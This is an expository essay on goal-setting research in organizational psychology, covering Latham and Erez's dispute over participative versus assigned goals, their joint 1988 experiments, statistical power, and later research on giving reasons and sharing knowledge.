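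These explanations make Latham's position more plausible, but they also limit it. They give no reason to expect people to commit to an unreasonable goal, or to one from a supervisor they distrust. In the toy experiment, the students with assigned goals heard why specific goals help and learned that the experimenter considered their number reasonable. Their success is much stronger evidence for assigning goals in a friendly way, with some explanation, than for giving orders.

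### How much the lack of a difference proves

Most of the groups in Latham's experiments were small. With 20 people in each of two groups, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one if she corrects for ability. That is larger than the typical advantage of a specific, difficult goal over a do-best condition. The 28 typists were in groups of 14 at most, which raises the detectable difference to about 1.1 standard deviations. Any one of Latham's experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit of participation, but it is less likely that nearly all of them missed a large one, particularly since the assigned group sometimes did slightly better.

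A bigger problem is that most participants were willing to pursue their goals from the start. In the toy experiment, goal acceptance averaged 3.89 out of 5, with no significant difference between groups. In the journal version, Latham and Steele (1983) state that all participants accepted their goals. Participation could in principle have raised the 3.89 average, but there were few reluctant students to win over. With a standard deviation of .69, only about one in ten would have scored below the midpoint if the scores followed a normal distribution.

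This isn't surprising, because the students were earning course credit, the task lasted 20 minutes, and the experimenter sat in the same room. In Barnard's terms, nearly any amount of stapling he could reasonably ask for was within their zone of indifference. Workers have more reason to resist a goal if they will have to live with it for months and suspect that management will raise it as soon as they reach it.

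Latham's results are therefore strong evidence against the general claim that people work harder when they have a say in their goals. They are much weaker evidence against Erez's model, which also predicts little difference between assigned and participatively set goals when nearly everyone accepts the goal anyway. Testing her view against Latham's would require assigning goals that many people were inclined to refuse.

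## The four experiments that Latham and Erez designed together

By the mid-1980s, Latham and Erez each had a series of studies with consistent results, but the two series conflicted, and neither researcher could explain the other's results. They agreed to design the next experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator. The *Journal of Applied Psychology* published the results in 1988 as *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*. A crucial experiment is one for which rival views predict different results, so at least one of the predictions must be wrong.

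Locke had ties to both sides. He and Latham had written against the claim that managers have a moral duty to let workers participate, and he often doubted that participation helped much. He had also hosted Erez for a postdoctoral year at the University of Maryland. Technion's *Rhythm of Career Life*, an account of her career, places the dispute in a period when she returned to Maryland on sabbatical to work with Locke and Latham.

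### The joint procedure

Christopher Castille described the method in a retrospective for SIOP, the American professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists. Latham and Erez first reviewed each other's studies. Then they met, with Locke present, and listed the differences between their experiments that might explain their different results, which gave them five hypotheses. Castille notes that the two had not necessarily considered all of these before, and that some could only have come from such a conversation. Published articles rarely include everything an experimenter says to participants.

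Latham and Erez planned two experiments, with two more to follow if needed, and conducted all four. Each directed two. All three researchers approved the instructions word for word, and research assistants who did not know the hypotheses ran the sessions.

An agreed script stops a researcher from adding a friendly remark in only one group, but it doesn't control tone of voice. Assistants who don't know what the researchers expect have less reason to sound warmer in one group than another. However, an assistant who gives one student an order and negotiates with the next can probably guess what the study is about.

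Psychologists now call this method adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) lists 17 such projects, of which Latham and Erez's is the earliest by ten years. Their project was not well known at first. After Locke told them about the 1988 article, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) apologized in *Erratum* to Latham, Erez and Locke for having presented a similar method as new a few months earlier.

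Isch and colleagues also heard from 29 researchers who had taken part in these projects. Most had found them harder than ordinary research, often because the two sides had defined their variables differently or argued at length about methods. The researchers seldom gave up their original theories. All 29 came from projects that were finished or nearly finished, and researchers whose collaborations broke down might well have described the experience more negatively.

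### The five suspected causes

Latham suspected that the tasks were part of the explanation. His participants did real jobs, or tasks that he presented as important, while Erez's did things like simulated scheduling, which he thought mattered less to them. People who already care about a task have a reason to pursue an assigned goal, but if the task seems pointless, having a say in the goal may be the only thing that makes them care. If he was right, participation should raise commitment on an unimportant task and make little difference on an important one.

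Latham and Erez had also meant different things by participation. In Latham's studies, each person agreed on a goal one-on-one with a supervisor or experimenter. Erez's participants discussed the goal in groups of five or six. Research at the time indicated that people were more committed to goals set by a group than to goals they set alone. Her results might therefore have come from the influence of other group members, as Lewin would have expected, rather than from having a say in the goal.

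The third hypothesis concerned what experimenters said when they assigned a goal. It turned out to be the most important one.

Another difference was that half the participants in Erez's work had set a goal of their own before the experimenter assigned or negotiated one. She and her colleagues had found that these people were less committed. The suggested explanation was that they felt misled, especially if the new goal was very high. A worker in the assembly shop might feel the same way if his supervisor asked what he could manage, heard "17 units", and then told him to make 24.

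The last original hypothesis was about culture. Erez had run experiments in Israel, which the researchers considered more collectivistic than the United States and Canada, where Latham worked. People with collectivistic values might respond better to a group decision and worse to an order. This hypothesis was the hardest to test because experimenters can't randomly assign people to a culture.

More differences emerged as the work went on. Erez had used a two-phase design to vary goal difficulty, so participants worked toward one goal and then another. She had told participants that they could reject goals they disagreed with. She had also given only the participative groups instructions meant to raise self-efficacy, so those groups received some encouragement as well as a say in their goals.

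### Two ways of assigning a goal

SIOP's retrospective shows that the two laboratories used very different scripts to assign a goal. Latham's experimenter first thanked the student for agreeing to take part, then explained why Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, had employed the researchers. After noting that the student now knew the task, he said "I would like you to do the following" and gave the goal. He ended with "This goal is difficult but attainable."

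Erez's experimenter reminded students that they had already practiced to get used to the task. The script continued, "you are asked to next attain a score of", followed by the number and the time limit. The script included no thanks, purpose or assurance that the student could reach the goal.

Latham's script is only about nine words longer than Erez's, not counting the blanks that each experimenter filled in, but the two differ much more in content. In the assembly shop, a supervisor following Erez's script would tell the workers that they have now tried out the new job and must make 20 units an hour until noon. If she followed Latham's, she would thank them, explain which customer was waiting for the units, ask them to make 20 an hour, and add that this was hard but that they could do it. With either script, she assigns the same goal without giving the workers any say in it.

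Latham often added more. In the 1981 arithmetic experiment, for example, Latham and colleagues told students that people with specific, hard goals get results, and had each student say the goal aloud before starting. The students who negotiated their goals heard the same things, so these features can't explain differences between the groups in that experiment. But they may help explain why most of the students in the assigned group accepted their goals.

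The researchers came to call Erez's approach "tell" and Latham's "tell and sell". Each laboratory normally used its own script for assigned goals, so the two had compared participation with different baselines.

### First experiment: brainstorming

In the first experiment, 94 MBA students did the kind of brainstorming task that Latham had used in 1979. The researchers presented the task to some students as important and to others as unimportant, and compared different ways of setting the goal.

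Commitment was about the same however the goal was set. The averages for the groups with goals ranged from 5.17 to 5.44 on a seven-point scale. The students were fairly committed, even those who were assigned a goal for a task of no apparent importance. The results were similar to Latham's earlier ones and did not show the effect that Erez had found.

The experimenters accidentally used different goals in the important and unimportant conditions, which weakens part of this experiment. If students in the two conditions performed differently, the reason could be the importance of the task or the difficulty of the goal. Comparing assigned with participatively set goals is safer, provided the students compared were told the same thing about the task and had the same goal.

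But Latham hypothesized that participation would help more on an unimportant task than on an important one, and testing this meant comparing the benefit of participation across conditions whose goals differed in difficulty. That difference could distort the comparison if harder goals discouraged people who had no say in them more than people who did. An easier goal in the unimportant condition, for example, could then have hidden the effect Latham expected.

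The researchers disclosed the mistake in the article. Castille considers such openness about errors highly unusual, even among papers published decades later.

### Second experiment: harder goals

The goals in the first experiment may have been too easy for anyone to reject. Erez and Zidon had found that rejection becomes a problem as goals approach the limit of what people can do. So in the second experiment, the researchers gave 64 students harder goals and again varied the importance of the task.

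This time, students with an assigned goal on a task that seemed unimportant had an average commitment of 4.00, the midpoint of the scale, while the averages in the other groups ranged from 5.44 to 5.81. Either having a say in the goal or believing that the task was important was enough to keep commitment up.

Latham had predicted that pattern, and it also supports Erez, because it shows that assigning a hard goal can reduce commitment substantially.

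How to test for such a pattern statistically was disputed. The usual method, analysis of variance, tests separately for the overall effects of importance and of how the goal was set, and for an interaction, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. When a single group differs from all the others, this method divides the difference among the three effects and may find none of them statistically significant.

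Suppose there are four groups of 16 students. Three groups average 5.6 and the fourth averages 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.8 in each. Comparing the fourth group with the other three combined gives a *t* statistic of 3.1, well above the 2.0 needed for significance. But in the usual analysis of the same data, each of the three effects has a *t* of only 1.8, so a researcher would report no significant effects.

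The alternative is to test the one group against the rest, as the statistician Philip Bobko had proposed in 1986. Simulations of how well this worked were still under way when Latham, Erez and Locke wrote their article. Strube and Bobko (1989), in *Testing Hypotheses About Ordinal Interactions*, later reported that the usual analysis had noticeably low power to detect such patterns, often showing overall effects but missing a real interaction. The versions of Bobko's test detected the pattern about equally well, but some were more prone to false positives than others.

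False alarms can arise because one group may be lowest even when the two conditions have no special effect in combination. If importance and participation in the example each added 0.8 to commitment regardless of the other condition, the averages would be 4.0, 4.8, 4.8 and 5.6, and the lowest group would still be well below the average of the rest. A researcher therefore needs to check that the remaining groups are alike. In the second experiment they were within 0.37 of a point of one another, and the group that differed was the one Latham had predicted would differ.

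The students with assigned goals on the unimportant task were less committed, but they did not perform correspondingly worse. The results showed the first step of the two-step model that Erez had proposed with Earley and Hulin, in which participation affects commitment, but not the second, in which commitment affects performance.

The experiment was too small to rule out the second step. In the same invented figures, the fourth group's commitment is about 0.9 standard deviations below the other groups'. If performance changes by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of commitment, as in the earlier illustration of the model, the fourth group's performance should be about 0.27 standard deviations lower. An experiment with 64 students would have only about a 15% chance of detecting that difference. The students may also have kept working for reasons unrelated to the goal, such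 as politeness toward the experimenter.

### Third experiment: tell, sell or negotiate

The third experiment tested the two scripts. The researchers gave 135 students a class-scheduling task, the type Erez had used, and compared tell instructions, tell-and-sell instructions and participation.

The goal was six times the student's score in a practice session, so a student who scored 2 would aim for 12. This ties the goal to ability, which prevents the participative group from gaining an advantage by choosing harder goals. The method is fairly coarse, since each extra point in practice adds six to the goal, and a student who got lucky in practice would have a harder goal than their ability justified. But such luck should affect all three groups about equally.

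Students in the tell group heard little more than the number. The tell-and-sell instructions followed Latham's practice of also justifying the goal, usually by giving a purpose for the work and saying that the goal was difficult but attainable. Students in this group still had no influence over the goal. Comparing them with the tell group therefore shows the effect of adding an explanation, and comparing them with the participative group shows the effect of adding negotiation as well.

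How the goal was set made a difference to the performance of students with low ability:

| Way of setting the goal | Average score, low-ability students | Difference from tell |
|---|---|---|
| Tell | 10.25 | |
| Tell and sell | 12.78 | +2.53 (25%) |
| Participation | 14.35 | +4.10 (40%) |

Explaining the goal produced about three-fifths of the improvement that negotiating it did. Latham and Erez concluded that tell-and-sell goals were as effective as participatively set ones, so they did not regard the remaining 1.57-point difference as a real advantage for participation.

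The gap may nevertheless have been too small for this experiment to detect reliably. If the students were evenly divided among the three groups and half of them counted as low in ability, each average comes from 22 or 23 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. A gap of 1.57 points would be that large only if the standard deviation were less than 2 points, and scores on a task like this probably vary more. The result is consistent with explanation working as well as participation, but also with participation working slightly better.

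Commitment was high in the participative condition, at 5.49 in one subgroup and 5.72 in the other. The article also gives a combined average of 5.30, which must be a mistake because the combined average has to lie between the two subgroup figures.

Latham and Erez traced the effect on performance to self-efficacy and commitment. How the goal was set changed students' confidence and commitment, and more confident and committed students performed better. Researchers test for this chain, called mediation, by checking whether the difference between groups shrinks when they compare people with similar scores on the intermediate variables. If the curt order lowers performance mainly by making students less confident, equally confident students should perform about the same whichever instructions they heard.

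This would help explain why the instructions mattered to low-ability students. A student who has struggled in practice and is then assigned a goal six times as high has good reason to doubt she can reach it. Being told that the goal is attainable gives her some evidence from a person who presumably knows the task. Salancik thought an assigned goal could motivate in this way. A student who did well in practice needs the assurance less because she has less reason to doubt herself.

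Mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison of the three groups because the researchers randomized the instructions but not the students' confidence or commitment. A student may feel confident, for example, because she is good at the task. The experiment also could not separate two parts of Latham's approach, explaining the goal's purpose and telling people that they can reach it. That would require an experiment in which some participants heard only the purpose and others only the reassurance.

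### Fourth experiment: permission to refuse

The fourth experiment was by far the smallest, with 28 students in groups of 9, 7 and 12. It used features of Erez's earlier procedure, including a second goal harder than the first and an invitation to reject goals. It had no tell-and-sell group, so it could not repeat the main comparison of the third experiment.

Setting a harder second goal resembles working life more closely than a single 20-minute session does, because management may well raise a target once workers reach it. Some participants refused the second goal.

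Latham and Erez could reasonably disagree about the effect of inviting students to refuse a goal. In Erez's view, students normally go along with an experimenter out of politeness, and permission to refuse reveals reluctance they already had. A skeptic could reply that the experimenter created the reluctance by suggesting it, and that few supervisors tell their staff to turn down any target they dislike.

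The invitation also makes it easier to find a link between commitment and performance, because it allows commitment to vary more. Suppose the two correlate .30 in a group where some people are keen on the goal and others reject it. If commitment varied only half as much and its effect on performance were the same, the correlation would drop to about .16. Erez and Latham could therefore have obtained different correlations even if commitment affected performance in the same way in both laboratories.

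Refusals complicate the analysis, particularly in a group of seven. As in Latham's arithmetic experiment, leaving out those who refused would hide the effect that Erez thought most important, but keeping them means the averages include people who were not pursuing the goal. The sample was in any case too small to detect anything but a very large effect. A comparison of the two smallest groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, which is roughly two to three and a half times the typical benefit of a specific, difficult goal.

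### The nine factors compared

The table ranks the nine differences between the laboratories by their effects, following the summary in SIOP's retrospective. Factors with the same rank are in no particular order. Task importance is near the bottom because it generally had little effect, although it protected commitment to hard assigned goals in the second experiment.

| Rank | Factor | Effect on commitment | Effect on performance |
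|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions for assigned goals (tell, or tell and sell) | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Goal difficulty | Yes | No |
| 2 | Setting one's own goal beforehand | Yes | No |
| 2 | Instructions meant to raise self-efficacy | Yes | No |
| 2 | Invitation to reject goals | Yes | No |
| 6 | Task importance | Little or none | Little or none |
| 6 | Group discussion | Little or none | Little or none |
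| 6 | Cultural values | Little or none | Little or none |
| 6 | Two-phase design | Little or none | Little or none |

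## What the joint experiments settled and what their authors still disputed

Latham and Erez concluded that their laboratories had differed mainly in how they assigned goals. According to SIOP's retrospective, they also agreed that explaining a goal works as well as negotiating it.

Scores from the third experiment show how a difference in instructions could lead two careful researchers to opposite conclusions. Low-ability students who negotiated their goals scored 4.10 points higher than those given tell instructions, but only 1.57 points higher than those given tell-and-sell instructions. With a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, those gaps are about 0.87 and 0.33 standard deviations. If these gaps are the true ones and each researcher compares 20 low-ability students who negotiate their goals with 20 who don't, the one using tell instructions will find a significant benefit of participation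 about three times in four, and the one using tell-and-sell instructions less than one time in five.

### The closing statements

The 1988 article ends with a comment from each researcher. Latham called the work "science at its best". Erez thought the method mattered as much as the result, because other researchers with a dispute could use it too. Locke remarked on how many procedural details can differ between people supposedly studying the same thing. The three disagreed about how to interpret those details.

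Latham regarded the brevity of Erez's instructions and her invitation to reject goals as confounds, meaning factors that varied along with participation and may have caused its apparent effect. In his view, Erez had compared two groups of students, one that had both a say in their goals and a friendly conversation and one that had neither, and had attributed the whole benefit to participation.

Erez regarded the same features as conditions under which participation matters. In statistics, these are called moderators, variables that change the strength of the relation between two others. Some supervisors give curt orders, and some employees can refuse a target or quietly ignore it. An experimenter who is always friendly and never mentions refusal may be leaving out the circumstances in which participation is useful.

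They were partly answering different questions. A psychologist testing whether participation has an effect of its own must keep courtesy and explanation equal across groups, so Latham is right about the brief instructions. A manager whose supervisors assign goals curtly and without explanation may only want to know what would happen if they negotiated the goals instead. For her, the 4.10 points are a relevant estimate, whatever caused the gain. She could get much of that gain in less time by having the supervisors explain the goals they assign.

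Erez has a better case on the invitation to reject goals. An invitation that everyone in an experiment hears doesn't favor one group the way a friendlier script does, though it can still moderate the effect of how the goal is set. The self-efficacy instructions are a much clearer confound because only her participative groups heard them.

Another group in the third experiment might have narrowed the disagreement. The experimenter could have isolated the effect of having a say by asking some students to write down a goal and then starting the clock, without discussion or encouragement. Erez and Arad came fairly close to this with a secret ballot, and concluded that involvement in setting the goal helped.

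### Whether compliance distorts the results

Erez thought the real artifact was compliance with the experimenter. An artifact is a result caused by how researchers run an experiment, not by what they are studying. If students pursue assigned goals out of politeness, those goals may look more effective in a laboratory than they would among people who feel free to refuse. Locke had mediated the dispute, but he sided with Latham on this point.

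A good argument for their position is that students go along with an experimenter much as employees follow orders within Barnard's zone of indifference. Inviting students to turn down a goal could therefore make the laboratory less like a workplace.

Erez's objection has more force when the work lasts longer, because workers then have many chances to neglect a goal while the supervisor is away. The typists and engineers in Latham's longer studies accepted their assigned goals on questionnaires, but people may do that to be agreeable. A better test is to stop asking for the work and see who continues, as some later researchers did in experiments on giving reasons.

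### Whether explained goals really matched negotiated ones

Only the third experiment compared tell-and-sell instructions directly with participation, and its evidence that they work equally well is weak.

The two groups had 28 and 25 low-ability students. With a standard deviation of 4.7, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

4.7 × √(1/28 + 1/25) ≈ 1.3 points.

The observed difference was 1.57 points, but a difference here has to be about 2.6 points, twice its standard error, to be statistically significant. If participation did raise scores by 1.57 points over an explained goal, an experiment of this size would have only a 22% chance of detecting it.

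A researcher would need about 142 low-ability students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The third experiment had 135 students in total, of all abilities.

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Here the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.0 point in favor of explaining the goal to 4.2 points in favor of negotiating it. The upper figure is greater than the 2.53 points that separated tell-and-sell from tell instructions, so negotiation could add more to an explanation than the explanation added to a curt order.

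To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers must decide in advance on the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual procedure requires the whole 90% confidence interval to fall within that margin. For the third experiment, this interval runs from 0.6 points in favor of explanation to 3.7 in favor of participation. The methods would count as equivalent only if a difference of 3.7 points, or 0.8 standard deviations, were too small to matter. A difference of 0.8 standard deviations is at the top of the range Locke and Latham reported for the entire benefit of a specific, difficult goal over a do-best condition.

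A reasonable margin would be much narrower. If the two methods were equally good, a researcher would need about 190 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations.

Latham's earlier experiments make the agreed conclusion more believable than the third experiment does by itself. If negotiating a goal had a true advantage of a third of a standard deviation, the participative group would do better in about 85% of comparisons with 20 people in each group. In his experiments, the two groups usually performed almost equally and the assigned group sometimes did slightly better, which suggests a smaller advantage or none. However, most of those participants were willing and able to do what he asked. For people who struggle with the task, the best estimate is still that an explanation provides a good part of the benefit of negotiation, and possibly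 all of it.

### What the explanation was about

In 2002, Locke and Latham summarized the result by saying that an assigned goal works as well as a participatively set one if people are told its "purpose or rationale". The explanation in the third experiment was mainly about why the students could reach the goal, although readers will probably take the phrase to mean a reason why the goal matters.

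A supervisor in the assembly shop could give either kind of reason for a goal of 20 units an hour. She might say that a large delivery is due on Friday, which explains why the goal matters but gives the worker no reason to think he can reach it. Or she might say that he made 17 units an hour while he was still learning the job, so 20 should be within his reach. That gives him a reason to think he can do it, but doesn't explain why he should care.

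Expectancy-value theory holds that people's motivation depends on two separate things: how much they value a task and whether they expect to succeed at it (Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues, 2018, *Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance*). Some versions multiply the two. The figures below are invented, with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Doubtful worker | Confident worker |
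|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| After hearing why the goal matters (value rises to 0.7) | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| After hearing why the goal is reachable (expectation rises to 0.6 and 0.95) | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.48 |

In this model, a purpose helps confident workers more, while reassurance helps workers who doubt themselves far more. The third experiment's results for low-ability students, including the role of self-efficacy, are consistent with the idea that reassurance caused much of the effect. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the model is simple and the students' commitment also changed.

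A manager who applies the result after reading only the later summary may explain the purpose of a hard goal but give people no reason to think they can reach it.

### Research on giving people reasons

Most of the later experiments on reasons come from self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed to explain how people come to do things willingly. The theory is particularly concerned with tasks nobody would do for fun. A worker may keep up 20 units an hour to avoid a reprimand, because he would feel guilty if he fell short, or because he thinks the work is worth doing. In the theory, the first two motives are controlled and the third is autonomous. A worker driven by guilt would therefore not count as willingly dedicated, even if he keeps going when his supervisor leaves the room.

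In 2017, Steingut, Patall and Trimble published a meta-analysis that statistically combined 23 experiments comparing giving a reason for a task with giving none. Vansteenkiste and colleagues, who include Patall, report that reasons had medium-sized effects on people's sense of autonomy and on how much they valued the task, but small effects on engagement and performance. Reasons had more effect on value and engagement when the task was dull.

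Reasons also made people feel less competent, although few of the experiments measured this. In 1988, by contrast, the fuller instructions seem to have helped partly by making students more confident. The contrast is easier to understand if the reasons were of different kinds. Telling someone that a task is important may raise the stakes without making success seem more likely. Jang (2008), for example, recommends reasons that reveal a lesson's hidden value, show that it deserves effort, or help students find personal meaning in it, none of which involves telling students that they can do it.

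The meta-analysis therefore supports giving reasons in general, but it does not replicate the tell-and-sell result. The effect sizes also differ. Low-ability students scored about 0.54 standard deviations higher with tell-and-sell instructions than with tell instructions, whereas a small effect is conventionally about 0.2.

Some of the individual experiments bear on Erez's worry about compliance. In 1994, Deci and three colleagues had university students do a boring activity. They varied whether the experimenter gave a reason for it, used inviting language, and acknowledged that the students might not enjoy it. The more of these elements students had experienced, the more they valued the activity and the longer they continued it afterward, when they were free to do as they liked. Since nobody was asking them to continue, simple obedience is a poor explanation. A few students who had experienced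 few or none of these elements also continued, but their persistence had little to do with whether they valued the activity. Vansteenkiste and colleagues suspect that these students felt they ought to continue.

That experiment combined reasons with courtesy, as Latham's script did. Jang varied only whether students heard a reason before a statistics lesson. Those who heard none became less engaged as the lesson went on, while those who heard one mostly stayed engaged and understood the concepts better. This is better evidence that a reason can help without extra friendliness, at least during a single class.

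Not every reason works. In a physical education class, teachers told some students that a new exercise was "important for their future". These students felt more guilt about not trying but did not come to see the exercise as worthwhile. Vansteenkiste and colleagues attribute this to the reason being vague. They also warn against justifying a demand by saying that someone higher up has imposed it. A supervisor who explains a goal by saying "head office wants 20" may well make it feel more imposed.

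Giving more reasons doesn't necessarily help either. In another experiment, students read about recycling after hearing that it would save them money, that it would benefit the community, or both. Those who heard both reasons were less involved and performed worse than those who heard only about the community. If this result applies to work, a supervisor who adds a bonus to a good explanation of why the delivery matters could weaken the explanation's effect. However, a single experiment with students is weak evidence for that.

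A supervisor can also take a middle course between explaining a goal and negotiating it by asking people for their own reasons. He could keep the goal at 20 and ask why the worker thinks this week's output matters. The worker would then help justify the goal but not choose the number. In laboratory studies of a math task, Canning and Harackiewicz (2015) found that students with little confidence benefited most from a combination of their own reasons and ones the experimenter supplied. The supplied reasons may have given them a starting point for thinking of their own.

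Evidence from workplaces is scarcer. In a study of a reorganization at a Canadian telecommunications company, employees who thought management had explained the need for change considerately were more accepting of the change 13 months later. This suggests that the benefit of a good explanation can last much longer than a laboratory session. But employees who already liked the company may have judged both the explanation and the change more kindly.

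The experiments by Deci's group and Jang tested whether giving a reason is better than giving none, but no one in them negotiated a goal. They therefore covered only half of the comparison that Latham and Erez made. The claim that an explained goal works as well as a negotiated one needs its own replication, with hard goals, a curt order as the baseline, and enough participants who doubt they can succeed.

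### Adversarial collaboration since 1988

The joint experiments have since served as an example of research method. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who joined in the 2001 apology by Mellers and colleagues, did much to popularize adversarial collaboration. In 2003, he wrote that such projects would bring science closer to the ideal of a cumulative social product.

Isch and colleagues surveyed 29 researchers who had taken part in joint projects with their opponents. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their minds, about 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. None thought the results favored the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough. Still, 27 would take part in such a project again, nine of them only in the right circumstances.

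In their closing statements, Latham and Erez accepted the same results, and each reconciled them with their earlier views. The results partly supported both of them, so this need not have been stubbornness. Erez was right that participation can improve on an assigned goal, and Latham was right that a supervisor can get much of that improvement without it.

Researchers in the survey recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. Both sides trusted Locke, but he was not neutral on compliance. More recent arbiters have limited their own influence. One analyzed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which group was which.

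The researchers also advised opponents to write down their predictions and beliefs before collecting data. In a dispute like this one, opponents should also record the smallest difference between explained and negotiated goals that both sides would consider important. Latham and Erez could then have judged the 1.57-point gap against a figure they had agreed on before seeing the scores.

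## Whether participation helps by sharing knowledge

Edwin Locke thought that when participation helps, it does so mainly because people exchange information about the task, and only slightly because they become more committed to the goal. If he was right, much of the dispute between Latham and Erez was about the smaller of two effects. Locke, Alavi and Wagner (1997), in *Participation in Decision Making*, treated participation in general as a way of exchanging information, and Locke and Latham endorsed that view in their 2002 review of goal-setting research.

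Psychologists call participation's effect on knowledge cognitive and its effect on commitment motivational. The two are easier to tell apart when a say in the goal is separated from a say in the task strategy, the method for doing the work. The supervisor in the assembly shop can negotiate the goal and prescribe the method, or assign the goal and leave the method to the worker.

A conversation about how high to set a goal easily turns into one about how to do the task, because a supervisor who hears that a goal of 20 is too high will usually ask why. An experimenter who lets people negotiate a goal may therefore give them information that the comparison group never gets.

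### The experiment with the confusing directions

This seems to have happened in one of Latham's own experiments. In 1979, he and Lise Saari gave 90 students a brainstorming task and counted their ideas. Some students negotiated a goal with the experimenter, others were assigned one of those goals, and the rest were told to do their best. An earlier brainstorming experiment in the series had found no benefit of participation, but in this one the students who negotiated their goals improved significantly more than either of the other groups.

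Latham and Steele attribute the difference to confusing directions. The students who discussed their goals asked more clarifying questions than the others and apparently understood the task's requirements better. Harder goals could not explain the difference, because the two groups with goals had the same ones and accepted them about equally.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from an interview with the experimenter after the study. The experimenter did not know the hypotheses, which makes the recollection more credible. But researchers still need to test an explanation they find after a surprising result.

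If the explanation is correct, the experimenter gave the students useful knowledge, and clearer directions would have given the assigned group the same benefit in less time. Inviting questions might not have been enough. Latham and colleagues say that the experimenter encouraged some students to ask questions, as part of a supportive manner, but students with assigned goals still asked fewer questions overall. People may find it more natural to ask what a task involves while they are deciding how much of it to do.

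### Taking part in choosing the method

Latham and Steele took care to avoid the same problem in their toy-assembly experiment by giving the same amount of information to students who chose how to do the work and students who followed other people's choices. A pilot study had indicated that these choices made no difference to output. When the students rated how well they understood the job, they averaged 4.01 out of 5, with no significant difference between groups. Any benefit from choosing the method therefore had to be motivational.

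Choosing the method made hardly any difference to how many staples students used. Students who chose it clearly noticed that they had a say, rating their influence over it at 4.45 out of 5, compared with 1.39 for the others. But among students with a participatively set goal, those who chose their method averaged 326 staples and those who didn't averaged 324. Among students with an assigned goal, both groups averaged 318. In the do-best condition, students who chose their method used 17 fewer staples, but the difference was not significant.

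This is good evidence that choosing a method does little for output when all the available methods are equally good. Choosing between a red toy box and a green one is trivial, though, and people might respond more to having a say in something that affects them. The experiment also couldn't test what happens when one method is better than the others and somebody knows it, and Latham and Steele called for research on that question.

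Latham, Dawn Winters and Locke studied whether participation helps by sharing knowledge in an experiment published in 1994. The task was complex for the participants, so a good strategy could improve their performance considerably. The researchers examined participation in setting the goal separately from participation in working out the strategy. Some people worked out the strategy in a group, and others did it alone. Goal difficulty was kept equal using Latham's usual method.

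When goals were equally difficult, having a say in the goal made no significant difference to performance. But people who worked out the strategy with others performed significantly better than those who worked alone. The researchers attributed this advantage to task strategy and self-efficacy. People who took part in the discussion developed better methods and were more confident of succeeding, and both were associated with better performance.

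Together, the two experiments fit Locke's position well. Having a say in the method helped little when every method was equally good, and discussing the method helped when some were better than others. But the people in the comparison group of the 1994 experiment worked alone, and several people will usually think of more ideas than one. This benefit of pooling knowledge comes from working with colleagues, so a supervisor who asks a single worker for his opinion can expect less of it.

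### Complex and simple tasks

If participation helps by improving strategy, it should help more on complex tasks, where people can go wrong in more ways. Campbell and Gingrich tested this in 1986 in a field experiment with computer programmers. Each programmer was given either a simple or a complex program to write, and either took part in setting the goal or had it assigned. Participation improved performance on the complex programs but made no difference on the simple ones.

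Participation could help by sharing knowledge when a task is complex. A programmer and her manager can quickly agree on a deadline for a simple program because both know what the work involves. For a complex program, they would almost certainly need to discuss what it has to do and which parts to write first. In that discussion, the programmer may discover that she misunderstood the request, or the manager may learn that one feature will take longer than all the rest.

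But complex tasks also make people doubt themselves, as the low-ability students in Latham and Erez's third experiment probably did. A programmer who talks through a hard assignment with her manager may work better because she learned something, or because the manager plainly thinks she can do it. Campbell and Gingrich's result fits both explanations.

Measuring what people have learned makes it easier to choose between these explanations. *The impact of social interaction on performance of decision tasks* reports that social interaction improved people's knowledge and performance on complex decision tasks, but not their performance on simple ones. Locke would expect this pattern, although a gain in knowledge doesn't rule out a gain in confidence.

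### Who holds the knowledge

A complex task gives people something to discuss, but discussion improves the work only if someone has useful knowledge or the participants can work it out together. In *Locus of Knowledge as a Determinant of the Effects of Participation*, Scully, Kirkpatrick and Locke (1995) therefore shifted the focus from task difficulty to who holds the relevant knowledge. The table applies that idea to the assembly shop, assuming a better method exists.

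| Who knows the better method | What a discussion can add | What the supervisor could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the worker | She learns the method and can change the plan | Ask him about the method, then assign the goal |
| Only the supervisor | He learns the method | Explain it when she assigns the goal |
| Each knows part of it | They can combine the parts | Collect suggestions first, though she may miss how they fit together |
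| Both | Nothing new about the task | Assign the goal |
| Neither | Only what they work out together | Try out several methods |

Discussion is hardest to replace when the supervisor and the subordinate each know part of the answer. In other cases, the supervisor can get most of the cognitive benefit without negotiating the goal level. In the brainstorming experiment with the confusing directions, for example, only the person in charge had the needed knowledge.

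Scully and her co-authors were also interested in how participation affects people's feelings and perceptions, which need not follow the same pattern as performance. A discussion can leave the worker more satisfied even when both sides already know the best method. A company that surveyed its staff about participation might then get enthusiastic answers from departments where participation had not increased output.

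### From a worker's knowledge to a better plan

Participation helps by sharing a worker's valuable knowledge only if that knowledge improves the plan. The information-exchange account of Locke and colleagues can be divided into four steps. One person must know something the other doesn't, that person must say it, the information must change the plan, and the new plan must be better than the old one.

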